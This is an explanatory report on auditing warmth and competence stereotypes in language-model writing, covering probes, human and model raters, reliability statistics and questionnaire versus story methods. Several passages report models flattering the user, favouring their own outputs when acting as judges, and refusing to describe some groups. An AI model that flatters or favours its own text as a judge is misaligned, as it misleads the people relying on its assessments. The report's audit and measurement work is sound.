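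Researchers can also train an axis instead of subtracting averages. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small models each write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then trained linear probes to recover the traits from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each message. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for each of these numbers. The probes were right 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. Human annotators who compared pairs of messages mostly agreed with the intended traits, though less often for competence than for warmth. The probes therefore detect something readers also notice, at least in messages that a model wrote to display a trait.

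Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether such a direction influences a model's decisions. They averaged a model's internal numbers for statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. The result was a direction for expertise, which is close to the ability facet of competence. Adding it to the internal numbers of Gemma-2-2B while the model assessed job applicants raised the share it recommended hiring from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%.

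The researchers then gave three models work-related questions from users who mentioned their gender, race or income, and measured each model's internal expertise score for the user and the reading level of its answers. Race and gender affected the expertise score but had little effect on reading level, while income affected both. The differences didn't always follow the usual stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, gave high expertise scores to users who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income. How reliable the race and gender differences are is unclear, because the main text reports them but the figure's caption mentions no significant differences for either. The researchers measured only the reading level of the answers, so they could have missed bias in other features.

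These methods require access to a model's internal numbers, which developers publish for open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma but not for ChatGPT or Claude. For closed models, an auditor can still use embeddings from a separate model to project the generated text onto the two axes.

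## Scoring sentences with human raters and language models

Word counts and projections usually give a sentence one warmth score and one competence score, even when it describes two people. "Maria quietly corrected the mistakes that David had left in the accounts" makes Maria look competent and David look incompetent, and a single competence score can't record both. A human reader can easily rate such a sentence if the auditor names a target, meaning the person or group to rate. Language models can follow the same instructions, so auditors can use them as raters too.

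### Posts, targets and ratings

In January 2026, Ayesh and colleagues released what they describe as the first set of sentences with human ratings for warmth and competence. It contains 1,633 sentence-target pairs. About 90% of the sentences are social media posts from a 2016 collection on politicians and disputed topics such as abortion. The targets are Hillary Clinton (617 pairs), Donald Trump (409), women (313), Barack Obama (113), religious people (105), environmentalists (40) and nonreligious people (36). When a post about Clinton or Trump also mentioned Obama, the researchers added a second pair with Obama as the target.

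Between four and seven people rated each pair on each dimension, from −3 to +3, with 0 for neutral or not expressed. They rated trust, which corresponds to morality, separately from sociability, and mostly different people rated each dimension. Raters were supposed to score what the post's author seemed to think of the target, regardless of their own views. In one worked example, a post calls Clinton a liar who hides her emails. The suggested scores are −3 for trust but +2 for competence, on the grounds that deceiving people takes planning. Another example, a post demanding paid maternity leave, gets 0 on every dimension because it argues for a policy and doesn't describe what women are like.

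### How far the raters agreed

Split-half reliability measures whether a different panel of raters would produce similar averages. The researchers randomly split the ratings into two halves, averaged each half and correlated the two sets of averages, then repeated this 1,000 times. The sentences scored 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Mohammad's ratings of single words, which had more raters per item, scored above 0.94.

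Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely individual raters agree, compared with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two ratings. Suppose two people rate three sentences and give 2 and 3 to the first, −2 and −1 to the second, and 0 and 1 to the third. They differ by 1 every time, so the observed disagreement is 1. Across all 15 pairs of the six ratings, regardless of sentence, the average squared difference is 7. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

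If the sentences are more alike and the raters give 0 and 1 to each of them, the raters still differ by only one point, but the average difference over all 15 pairs falls to 0.6, and alpha drops to 1 − 1/0.6, or −0.67. Low alpha can therefore mean that raters disagree a lot, or that the texts vary so little that even small disagreements lower alpha sharply.

The table also shows how often two raters agreed on whether a rating was low, neutral or high. The last column gives the estimated number of raters needed for their average to reach a reliability of 0.8.

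| Dimension | Split-half reliability | Alpha | Same broad label | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.76 | 0.60 | 62.8% | 3 |
| Sociability | 0.68 | 0.50 | 62.8% | 4 |
| Competence | 0.56 | 0.30 | 52.2% | 10 |

The estimate treats alpha as the reliability of one person's rating and uses the standard formula for the reliability of the average of *k* raters, *k* × alpha / (1 + (*k* − 1) × alpha). For competence, the estimated reliability with five raters is 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68.

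As in the test with obituaries, low agreement among readers limits how well any automatic score can appear to perform. A measure's highest possible correlation with a set of ratings is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. Even a flawless competence score would correlate at only about 0.55 with one reader's ratings, and at about 0.83 with the average of five. An auditor who checks a score against a single colleague's opinion could reject a good measure.

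Adding raters helps if their disagreement is random, but some of it may come from the definition of competence. The guidelines, like Mohammad's lexicon, count power and dominance as competence, alongside ability. Their examples include "hitman" and "impunity" for high competence, and "bedridden" and "underfed" for low competence. A rater thinking of skill and one thinking of power will disagree about a brilliant scientist who is too ill to leave her bed, and averaging their ratings mixes two traits. Asking about ability and assertiveness separately would at least show which one raters disagree about.

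Raters may also find direct comparisons easier than a seven-point scale. When Deas and McKeown had four researchers judge which of two messages sounded warmer or more competent, alpha was 0.71. But a model had written those messages to display particular traits, which probably also made them easier to judge.

### Language models as raters

Ayesh and colleagues used 60% of their data to fine-tune BERTweet, a small language model for social media text, and kept 20%, or about 330 pairs, for testing. They also tested six larger models, giving them the same instructions as the human raters. They treated the average human rating, rounded to the nearest label, as the correct answer.

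The table compares three of these models with a baseline that always gives the most common label. The GPT results come from prompts without examples. For the broad labels, the baseline figure is the share of "low" labels in the whole dataset.

| Dimension | Rater | Exact label | Within one point | Low, neutral or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most common label | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Trust | BERTweet | 35% | 83% | 79% |
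| Trust | GPT-4o | 43% | 91% | 86% |
| Trust | GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 81% |
| Sociability | Most common label | 26% | 67% | 62% |
| Sociability | BERTweet | 46% | 88% | 81% |
| Sociability | GPT-4o | 44% | 92% | 80% |
| Sociability | GPT-5.2 | 31% | 83% | 83% |
| Competence | Most common label | 24% | 60% | 47% |
| Competence | BERTweet | 36% | 86% | 74% |
| Competence | GPT-4o | 34% | 80% | 63% |
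| Competence | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 73% | 49% |

Every model predicted the exact label less than half the time. Exact matching is a strict test, since all the human raters chose the same label in only 3% of cases. The models score much higher when answers within one point count as correct, but so does the baseline, which reaches 60% on competence without using the text. With about 330 test pairs, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

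GPT-5.2 rated competence poorly. It chose the right label out of three broad ones 49% of the time, and always answering "low" would have been right about 47% of the time. The older GPT-4o did better on most of the tests, so an auditor can't assume that a newer model is a better rater.

BERTweet was right 74% of the time on competence, but its average success rate across the three labels, counting each label equally, was only 51%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. Neutral pairs are rare in this dataset, so a rater that almost never answers "neutral" can still be right most of the time. In a typical reference, many sentences don't concern competence, and such a rater would wrongly label them as praise or criticism.

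Adding worked examples to the prompt often made the larger models worse. GPT-4o's exact accuracy on competence fell from 34% to 24%. The researchers examined 102 cases in which GPT-4o or Qwen2.5 made serious errors only when given examples. In 32 of GPT-4o's 39 cases, it had switched to "neutral". The models also took sarcasm literally or overreacted to it, and seemed to give more weight to surface features such as capital letters. In an audit, a tendency to answer "neutral" would understate how prevalent a dimension is.

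Deas and McKeown found a bias towards praise in three small open models. When they asked each model whether a message's author was warm or cold, the answers matched the intended trait 62% to 81% of the time, compared with 60% to 65% for competence. When they asked the models for an impression of "me", accuracy fell to between 48% and 57%, because the answers were nearly always flattering. An audit prompt should therefore ask about a third person.

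Later research on other labelling tasks is more encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models and paid crowd workers with human coders on 20 texts from each of 14 papers. The models' average alpha with the coders was 0.33, and the crowd workers' was 0.20. Models may therefore be a reasonable replacement for crowd workers, but an alpha of 0.33 is still low.

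Three models that give Maria the same score may all be making the same mistake, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examines the written instructions that software projects give to AI programs. It measured agreement with kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Models agreed with one another at 0.67 to 0.80, but with human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52.

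### A classifier for agentic and communal language

Auditors can also train a small classifier on text similar to what they are auditing. Wan and Chang (2024) did this for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*. Their classifier labels each sentence as agentic (focused on achievement) or communal (focused on relationships and service).

One study had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies, producing an agentic and a communal version of each. In one pair, the agentic version describes someone as in charge of people and projects, while the communal version describes them as part of various teams. Two native English speakers then labelled the results, and a third settled difficult cases. The final dataset had 3,724 sentences, and the labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90). A fine-tuned BERT model labelled 91.69% of the test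 sentences correctly.

The paper reports an accuracy of only 46.65% for matching words against lists. A program that called every sentence communal would have scored the same, because 174 of the 373 test sentences were communal, so the result is little evidence about word counting in general. The 91.69% is probably too high, because the test sentences came from the same process as the training sentences, in which ChatGPT exaggerated the contrast by design.

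To compare groups, Wan and Chang subtract the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. In reference letters by ChatGPT, this gap was 9.3 percentage points larger for men than for women. The measure suits cases like those of Maria and David, but it is closer to a comparison of prevalence than of direction. It has no label for a cruel or incompetent person, and no neutral label, so "She joined the firm in 2015" must count as agentic or communal. Because the two percentages add up to 100, a group also can't score high on both or low on both.

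Some ready-made tools measure how readers see the writer of a text. Guenoun and Zlatev's *Package 'warmthcompetence'* provides software that estimates how warm or competent people seem to readers when they write about themselves. Applied to a reference for Maria, it would at best score her referee, not Maria.

### From angry posts to polished references

About 70% of the pairs in Ayesh and colleagues' dataset concern Clinton, Trump or Obama, and around 60% of all the pairs are low on trust or sociability. A model can do fairly well on such posts just by telling insults from praise. It could also get many competence ratings right this way, because they correlated at 0.61 with the general sentiment of the post and at 0.67 with the trust ratings, even though mostly different people rated trust and competence.

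References and biographies written by chatbots contain little hostility, so the auditor needs to distinguish "caring" from "reliable" and "diligent" from "brilliant". A good result on political insults doesn't show that a rater can make these distinctions. Agreement between human raters may also be lower, since alpha falls when texts are alike. But sarcasm, a common source of error in the posts, should be rarer in references.

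A model's training data also includes a lot of writing about famous people such as Trump, so its rating of a post's attitude toward him may be based partly on that writing. This can't happen with an invented accountant. Human raters also agreed more about politicians than about groups. Alpha for trust was 0.67 for Trump and 0.61 for Clinton, while alpha for women, religious people, nonreligious people and environmentalists never exceeded 0.41 on any dimension. The overall figures therefore make groups look easier to rate than they are.

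### When a model rates its own kind of text

A model may favour text it wrote. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognise and prefer their own outputs, and that those better at recognising them tend to prefer them more strongly. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), all the tested models that work with images as well as text showed some preference for their own output, and some also favoured output from related models.

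Researchers still disagree about how much of this preference is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better, a possibility that earlier tests often failed to rule out. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

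Self-preference would distort a comparison between two chatbots much more than one between women and men. If one model wrote all the references, a general preference for its style should raise women's and men's scores about equally.

Shared stereotypes don't cancel out in this way. A rating model might classify "Maria organised the team" as helpfulness and "David organised the team" as leadership, and so report a difference between two identical descriptions. It could also miss a real difference if it has learned the same associations as the model that wrote the text. Replacing names and pronouns before rating prevents the false difference, but the rating model may still miss real ones.

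Auditors can at least avoid having a model rate its own output. *Same question, different history* (2026) used raters from two developers and never let a rater label output from its own model. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) used six model raters, two from each of three developers, and found that the main differences between developers remained when it recalculated the results without each developer's pair in turn. These precautions reduce the risk of favouritism towards one developer's models, but models from different developers learn from similar text and may share its stereotypes.

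### Checking an automatic score against people

Whichever method the auditor chooses, the best check is to have people rate a sample of the text under audit. The auditor should first decide how closely the automatic scores must match those ratings. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) set such a rule before labelling 17,930 turns of conversation. A model qualified for a label only if its agreement with the human answers came within 0.05 of the agreement between two human coders. If people barely agree on a label, a poor model would also qualify under this rule, so the auditor should set a minimum level of human agreement as well.

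The sample for human raters should cover every group and type of prompt, with extra texts from rare categories. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to women in controlling relationships, is a useful example. Its human coders labelled 542 responses, about 15% of the total, without knowing which system had written each one. The responses came from every system and language, with rare outcomes oversampled. Agreement with the automatic labels ranged from a kappa of 0.91 for the overall outcome to 0.65 for whether a response countered self-blame, so agreement should be checked separately for each dimension. An auditor who oversamples rare texts must give them less weight when calculating averages.

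Several people should then rate each text independently, with names and pronouns masked so that they can't rely on their own stereotypes. The estimates from alpha suggest three or four raters for trust and sociability and about ten for competence, though other texts may need more or fewer. The auditor should keep the texts on which raters disagree. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, tested three models as raters of warmth and competence only on items where both human annotators agreed. Excluding the other items avoids arguments over the right answer but removes the hardest cases.

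*What Users Cannot See* (2026) explains that a model can agree with the average human rating more closely than two people agree with each other without being a better rater than either, because averaging smooths out individual quirks. GPT-4o's 86% agreement with the human average on trust, against 63% between pairs of people, is such a comparison. *Conduct Under Pressure* describes a fairer test, which leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the rest.

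When one label is rare, two raters who almost always choose the common one will often agree by chance. In *Same question, different history*, two models gave the same answer 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.60 because one of the two labels applied to about 5% of responses. Openly cold sentences are likely to be just as rare in references, so the auditor should report both percent agreement and kappa.

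Finally, the auditor should test whether errors differ by group, because a score can correlate well with human ratings and still favour one group. In this invented example, the automatic score finds women warmer than men by 0.3 points:

| | Automatic warmth | Human warmth | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Men | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The whole difference comes from the scoring. Human readers, who couldn't see the names, found the two sets of references equally warm.

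Detecting such an error takes a fairly large sample. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, 200 texts per group give a margin of error of about 0.2 points on the difference between groups, and 800 per group give about 0.1. A sample of 200 per group could therefore reveal the error in the table, but not show that a measured difference of 0.1 points is real.

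## Obtaining descriptions from a model

What a score means depends on how the auditor obtained the text. One way is to give the model a questionnaire like those psychologists give people, asking how society rates a group. The other is to have the model write about a member of the group, for instance in a reference letter or a story, and then score the result.

Questionnaires are inexpensive to run, cover many groups and produce numbers that an auditor can compare with human surveys. But few people ask a chatbot to rate a group's sincerity from 1 to 5. A sociologist could also report common stereotypes accurately on a questionnaire without repeating them in a reference letter. The answers therefore show which stereotypes a model can report, but not how often its users will encounter them. Free writing is closer to what users receive, but it is harder to score, varies more between attempts,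 and shows only how the model responds to the prompts the auditor tried.

### Asking how society rates a group

*STEREOMAP* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023) adapted the surveys by Fiske and colleagues for language models and tested Google's Bard and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The original prompt asked how competent, warm or sincere American society considers a group, told the model to leave its personal beliefs aside, and requested a rating from 1 to 5 with reasons. An extended version, which covered nearly 100 groups, asked for five keywords, then the reasons for them, then ratings on 12 traits, including two for each of the four facets. The researchers averaged the ratings over ten runs.

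The models' answers resembled those of Americans. With the original prompt, all three models put elderly people in a cluster with higher warmth than competence, and homeless people in a cluster low on both. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard put Asians, Jews and rich people in a cluster with higher competence than warmth. The emotion ratings fitted the theory less well, because the cluster low on both dimensions received the highest ratings for both contempt and pity.

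A group's position could change with the version of the questionnaire. Bard's cluster containing elderly people averaged 4.18 for warmth and 3.49 for competence in the original version, but 3.51 and 3.55 in the extended version, so the mixed stereotype had disappeared. The extended version also included more groups, which changed the clusters, so the new wording may not fully explain the difference.

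### Choosing between two groups

Ratings on a five-point scale often fail to separate groups. When Wu, Li and Xue (2026) examined direct ratings of 98 groups in *SCoUT*, over a third of the groups had the same warmth score. They replaced the ratings with forced choices, in which the model must pick the warmer or more competent of two groups. They ran ten trials for each pair, and presented the groups in both orders because some models favour whichever option comes first. A model that always picked the first option would choose each group half the time, which correctly indicates no preference between them.

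To turn the choices into scores, they used the law of comparative judgment, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each group has a fixed position on a dimension, but that its apparent position varies a little each time someone considers it. The group that appears higher at that moment wins the comparison. The probability that group *i* beats group *j* is then:

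P(i beats j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here *u* is a group's average position and σ is the standard deviation of its apparent position. Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability. Suppose that nurses have a warmth of 1.0 and a σ of 0.6, and lawyers have a warmth of 0.2 and a σ of 0.8. The gap is 0.8 and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so nurses are chosen as warmer with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79%. Doubling both values of σ would lower the probability to about 66%. Equal positions always give 50%. A program searches for the values of *u* and σ that make the observed choices most likely.

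The scores predicted choices that the program had not used to calculate them. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) made the predicted choice in 95.8% of the remaining pairs for warmth and 95.4% for competence, compared with 50% for guessing. Small models were less predictable. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the scores predicted only 68.8% of warmth choices, but a prompt with an instruction to reason first raised this to 84.4%.

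Five models also ranked the groups in nearly the same order. With reasoning prompts, the average rank correlation between them was 0.923 for warmth and 0.969 for competence. This is good evidence of a shared pattern, but the study did not compare the rankings with people's ratings.

Scores from forced choices can't show whether a group is warm in absolute terms, because adding the same amount to every group's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Wu and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a model with faint preferences ends up with the same spread as a model with strong ones. This rescaling guarantees much of the wider spread that they present as an advantage over direct ratings. The ties in the direct ratings are better evidence for their method.

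### From choices to the model's internals

Wu and colleagues then looked for the same scores inside Llama 3.3, in its attention heads, the many small components that pass information between words in a text. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict a group's score from the head's output when the model read about the group. The best predictions correlated with the scores at 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. Picking the best of many heads exaggerates these correlations, but the top 1% of heads still averaged 0.73 and 0.79.

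The probes also worked on words they had not been trained on. The researchers tested them on the 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated adjectives on each dimension, using ratings from Fraser and colleagues. The average gap between the predictions for high and low words was 0.081 for warmth but only 0.038 for competence. For groups, the gap was larger for competence (0.125) than for warmth (0.087). The competence heads may therefore respond more to knowledge about particular groups than to the general idea of ability.

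To test whether these heads affect what the model writes, the researchers changed the heads' output while the model wrote reviews of professors. They scored the reviews with Wan and Chang's classifier for communal language. Pushing the heads towards low warmth reduced the average communal score from 57.5 to 40.4, and pushing them towards high warmth raised it to 86.7. However, reviews of Hispanic men became more communal when the heads were pushed towards low warmth.

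The heads that the researchers found through the questionnaire's forced choices also influence the wording of reviews, which links the questionnaire to free writing. This doesn't show that the model normally portrays groups differently. Without any intervention, the communal scores averaged about 57 for women and 59 for men, so these reviews did not contain the usual stereotype that women are warmer.

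### From ratings to decisions

A more recent audit asked models both to rate groups and to choose between individuals. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on China's 34 provincial-level regions. Three models came from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2) and three from American ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Each model rated its "default impression" of a region's residents from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits and four competence traits, and answered every question five times.

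Regions with higher competence ratings tended to have lower warmth ratings. The correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and all except GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. Qwen rated Shanghai 4.5 for ambition and 2.5 for caring, and Tibet 2.0 and 4.0. Differences in valence alone would not produce this pattern. Across the 31 mainland regions, economic output had an average correlation of 0.81 with competence ratings and −0.33 with warmth ratings.

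In the second part, the models chose between two people who differed only in their home region. Three tasks concerned education, such as picking a student for an exchange programme. In three others, the models chose which person was more likely to have a job of low, middle or high prestige, and the last three concerned romance, cooperation and trust. Each task presented every pair of regions in both orders, which gave 10,098 choices per model. A region's score was the share of its comparisons in which the model chose its candidate.

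Home region had a large effect on these choices. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region's candidate won every comparison and another's lost every one. The models mostly favoured the same regions, with average rank correlations of 0.85 for jobs, 0.74 for social choices and 0.60 for education. The figure for education was lower mainly because GLM-5.2 ranked the regions differently from the other five.

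Weak preferences could have produced these extreme results. The prompts required a choice even when the candidates seemed equal, so a model with a very slight but consistent preference would get the same scores as a strongly prejudiced one. With 34 regions, a perfectly consistent ranking gives the highest possible standard deviation of scores, 0.30, and most of the models came close to it on most tasks. The models also ranked differently depending on the format. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest regional differences in its ratings but some of the largest in its decisions, while GLM-5.2 had the largest in ratings and the smallest in decisions. An auditor who used only the ratings to pick the least biased model for screening applicants could therefore have chosen badly.

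The job tasks also resemble hiring less than they appear to. In these tasks, a model guessed which stranger was more likely to hold a given job, such as courier or company executive, and did not decide whom to employ. Being picked as the likely courier is no advantage, so the results for high-prestige jobs alone are a better guide to whether a model associates a region with success.

### Answers and stories can disagree

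Two studies of other kinds of bias directly tested whether short questions predict what models write. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one, a man and a woman have both left graduate school. One plans to get married and adopt children, and the other has a new job, but the text doesn't reveal which is which. In the question format, the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the story format, the model continues the text, and another model checks whether the continuation makes the woman the one who plans to start a family.

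Across ten models, the bias scores from questions and from stories were almost unrelated in English and slightly negatively related in Korean. All ten models wrote stereotyped continuations more often than counter-stereotyped ones.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared short tests of gender and occupation with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English. For example, they asked for a story about a child who grows up to have a given job and examined the character's gender. Among seven models, the one with the least bias on the short tests had the least bias in the writing tasks only as often as chance would predict. Results on the three writing tasks also had little relation to each other, so bias in bedtime stories may be a poor guide to bias in references.

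Samples of seven and ten models are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and neither study measured warmth or competence. The studies still show that an auditor can't assume that questionnaire results apply to writing, or that results from one kind of writing apply to another.

### Seven groups in surveys and stories

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used both approaches on the same groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. In August 2024 they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, all since replaced by newer models. They also surveyed 97 people online, most of them under 36, because earlier surveys had left out several of the groups.

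Each person answered three questions about each group, 21 in all. They rated how well society thinks a trait describes the group, chose the most fitting trait from a list, and gave keywords in their own words. The models answered similar questions at least ten times each.

The ratings by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had much the same pattern. Women scored highest on warmth and men on competence, nonbinary people scored low on both, and gay men, lesbians and bisexual people fell in between. The models' rankings of the groups agreed strongly with people's on competence and moderately on warmth. Gemini was the exception, because groups that scored high on one dimension in its ratings tended to score low on the other.

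The researchers used five prompts for the free writing. In three, they told the model to imagine a member of the group, or to imagine being one, and write a description. In the other two, they asked for a story about a character from the group or for help describing such a character. The paper reports 50 texts per group, which is hard to reconcile with running each of the five prompts five times. That would give 25 texts per group from each model, or 75 from all three.

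To score the keywords and stories, the researchers first looked up words in the four facet lists from the dictionaries by Nicolas and colleagues. These lists covered only 45% of the distinct keywords that people and models gave. For each remaining word, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of 11 warmth traits, and did the same for 11 competence traits. A word counted towards a dimension if the similarity exceeded 0.55, the threshold that agreed best with the dictionary.

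The 45% understates how much of what people say about groups the dictionaries cover, because it leaves out keywords such as "religious", which are in the dictionaries but concern neither warmth nor competence. Jeoung and colleagues, who counted matches on any dimension, found 61% to 68% of their models' keywords in the dictionaries, and 73% to 76% after reducing words to their base forms and matching some phrases by hand. Still, with only 45% matched, many classifications in the later study depended on the similarity threshold. The 22 traits in the comparison were all favourable, and opposites such as "friendly" and "unfriendly" often have similar embeddings, so a high similarity can't reliably distinguish praise from criticism. The resulting percentages are therefore closer to a measure of how often descriptions concern warmth or competence than of whether they portray a group as high or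 low on either.

The stories gave weaker and less consistent scores than the questionnaires. The groups' relative scores on competence still resembled those in the human survey, and most groups got more warmth words than competence words, but the groups were no longer clearly separated. This may be because models stereotype less in stories, or because events and scenery dilute the description of a character. The most common words for every group were generic, such as "eyes", "hair" and "village". The table shows some leading words for three groups.

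| Group | People's keywords | GPT-3.5's keywords | Distinctive words in GPT-3.5's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave | inclusive, diverse, empathetic | individual, character, community |
| Women | emotional, caring, weak | compassionate, empathetic, nurturing | presence, power, kindness |
| Men | strong, leader, confident | competent, assertive, traditional | dragon, demeanor, appearance |

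The plots of the stories differed more clearly than the scores. Male characters learned to climb and grew confident, while stories about nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters often focused on rejection and discrimination. Ostrow and Lopez support this with quotations and lists of words but do not count how many stories followed the pattern, so it is unclear how common it was. Judging whether such plots are harmful, or whether a word like "resilient" is a compliment, requires more than the scores.

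### Finding distinctive words with the odds ratio

The last column of the table comes from a measure that Ostrow and Lopez call the odds ratio. They took the idea from *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), a study of gender bias in reference letters. The measure finds words that are much more common in texts about one group than in other texts, so it needs no lexicon and can reveal stereotypes that nobody thought to look for.

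The odds of a word are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of words that are something else. Suppose that a model writes 10,000 words about nonbinary characters and 60,000 words about the other six groups:

| | "challenges" | Other words | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary characters | 30 | 9,970 | 0.00301 |
| Other six groups | 60 | 59,940 | 0.00100 |

The odds ratio is 0.00301 / 0.00100, or about 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the word was equally common in both sets of texts.

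Ostrow and Lopez define their measure slightly differently, as the probability of the word in texts about the group divided by its probability regardless of group. For a rare word, using probabilities instead of odds hardly changes the result, and in the example 0.003 / 0.001 is also 3. The choice of comparison texts has a larger effect. If "regardless of group" means all 70,000 words, the denominator is 90 / 70,000 and the result falls to 2.3, because the comparison includes the texts about nonbinary characters.

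Odds and probabilities differ substantially when an auditor counts whole stories instead of words. If "challenges" occurs in 40 of 50 stories about one group and 20 of 50 about another, it is twice as likely to appear in a story about the first group. The odds ratio, however, is (40 / 10) / (20 / 30) = 6, which a reader could mistake for "six times as likely".

Rare words can also produce huge ratios by accident. If one story about a man mentions a dragon six times, and the word occurs once in the 60,000 words about other groups, its odds ratio is about 36, far above that of "challenges". Something like this may explain why "dragon" tops GPT-3.5's list for men. An auditor can avoid most such cases by ignoring words that occur in only a few stories. The ratio is also undefined for a word that never occurs in the comparison texts, so it's common to add a small number, such as 0.5, to every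 count first.

### Wording the prompt and repeating it

Small changes in wording can have little effect on questionnaire results. When Jeoung and colleagues removed the instructions or the request for keywords from their prompt, the ratings varied by about 9% of their average. Di and colleagues got similar rankings of regions from Chinese and English prompts, with correlations of at least 0.75, although GLM-5.2's competence ratings were 0.74 points lower on average in English.

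Free writing lets a model respond more to the details of a request. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* distinguishes reference letters based on a bare description of the candidate from those based on a biography. Given only a bare description, the model has to invent the person's qualities, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Supplying a biography is closer to how an employer would use the model. If Maria's and David's biographies differ only in name and pronouns, any systematic difference between their letters must come from those words.

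Summaries of real material allow a further check, because the auditor can score the original as well. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had models summarise interviews in which 154 Black and White Americans told their life stories. In one, a Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of White people, and a summary turned this into "hatred for white people". That makes the speaker seem far colder than the interview did. To measure such shifts, the researchers took several summaries of each interview, averaged their scores, and compared the average *m* with the score *f* of the interview itself:

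relative change = 2 × (m − f) / (|m| + |f|)

If the interview scores 0.2 for warmth and the summaries average 0.3, the change is 2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.4. The formula is unreliable near zero, where many projection scores lie. A shift from −0.01 to 0.01 gives 2, the largest possible value, although the score has hardly changed. The plain difference between the two scores is safer in such cases.

Repeating a prompt reduces the effect of chance, but it can't reveal whether a result depends on that prompt. Suppose that an auditor can afford 500 pairs of references, each with one for a woman and one for a man. The difference in warmth within a pair has a standard deviation of 1 from chance alone, and the true average difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the overall average, is:

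√(0.2² / number of prompts + 1² / number of pairs)

With five prompts and 100 pairs for each, the uncertainty is √(0.008 + 0.002) = 0.10. With 50 prompts and ten pairs for each, the total is still 500 pairs, but the uncertainty falls to √(0.0008 + 0.002), or about 0.05. The temperature setting should match that of the product under audit, since a model at temperature zero may write nearly the same reference every time.

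### Refusals and flattering answers

Models sometimes decline to describe a group, and the missing answers can distort a comparison. In Jeoung and colleagues' study, Bard refused almost every question about "poor blacks", while text-davinci-003 refused no more than about 5% of questions about any group. Gemini initially refused about a third of the prompts from Ostrow and Lopez, who switched off its safety settings after finding that this made little difference to the answers it did give. The remaining refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group.

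If a model refuses the 30 prompts out of 100 that would have produced the coldest descriptions of a group, its portrayal of that group will seem warmer than if it had answered them all. An auditor should therefore report refusals for each group and prompt alongside the scores. Switching off safety settings helps to show what a model has learned, but the auditor also needs results with the settings that users have, because refusals are part of what users receive. A model treats requests differently if it writes a story about a heterosexual couple but gives a warning when asked for one about a gay couple.

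Models also tend to give higher ratings than people do. In Ostrow and Lopez's survey, people's average ratings of the groups ranged from about 2 to 4, but the models' ranged from about 3 to 4. In the regional audit, every model's average for every trait was above the midpoint of 3. Training that discourages offensive answers is a likely cause. The questions may contribute too, because the ratings covered only favourable traits. Ostrow and Lopez left words like "cold" out of the models' lists because they had found that models often refused to rate groups on unfavourable traits.

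A rating of 3.2 may be the lowest a model gives any group, even though it would be a fairly good rating from a person. Comparing rankings avoids this problem but discards the size of the differences, so it is best to report the original ratings too.

### Labels, names and unmarked groups

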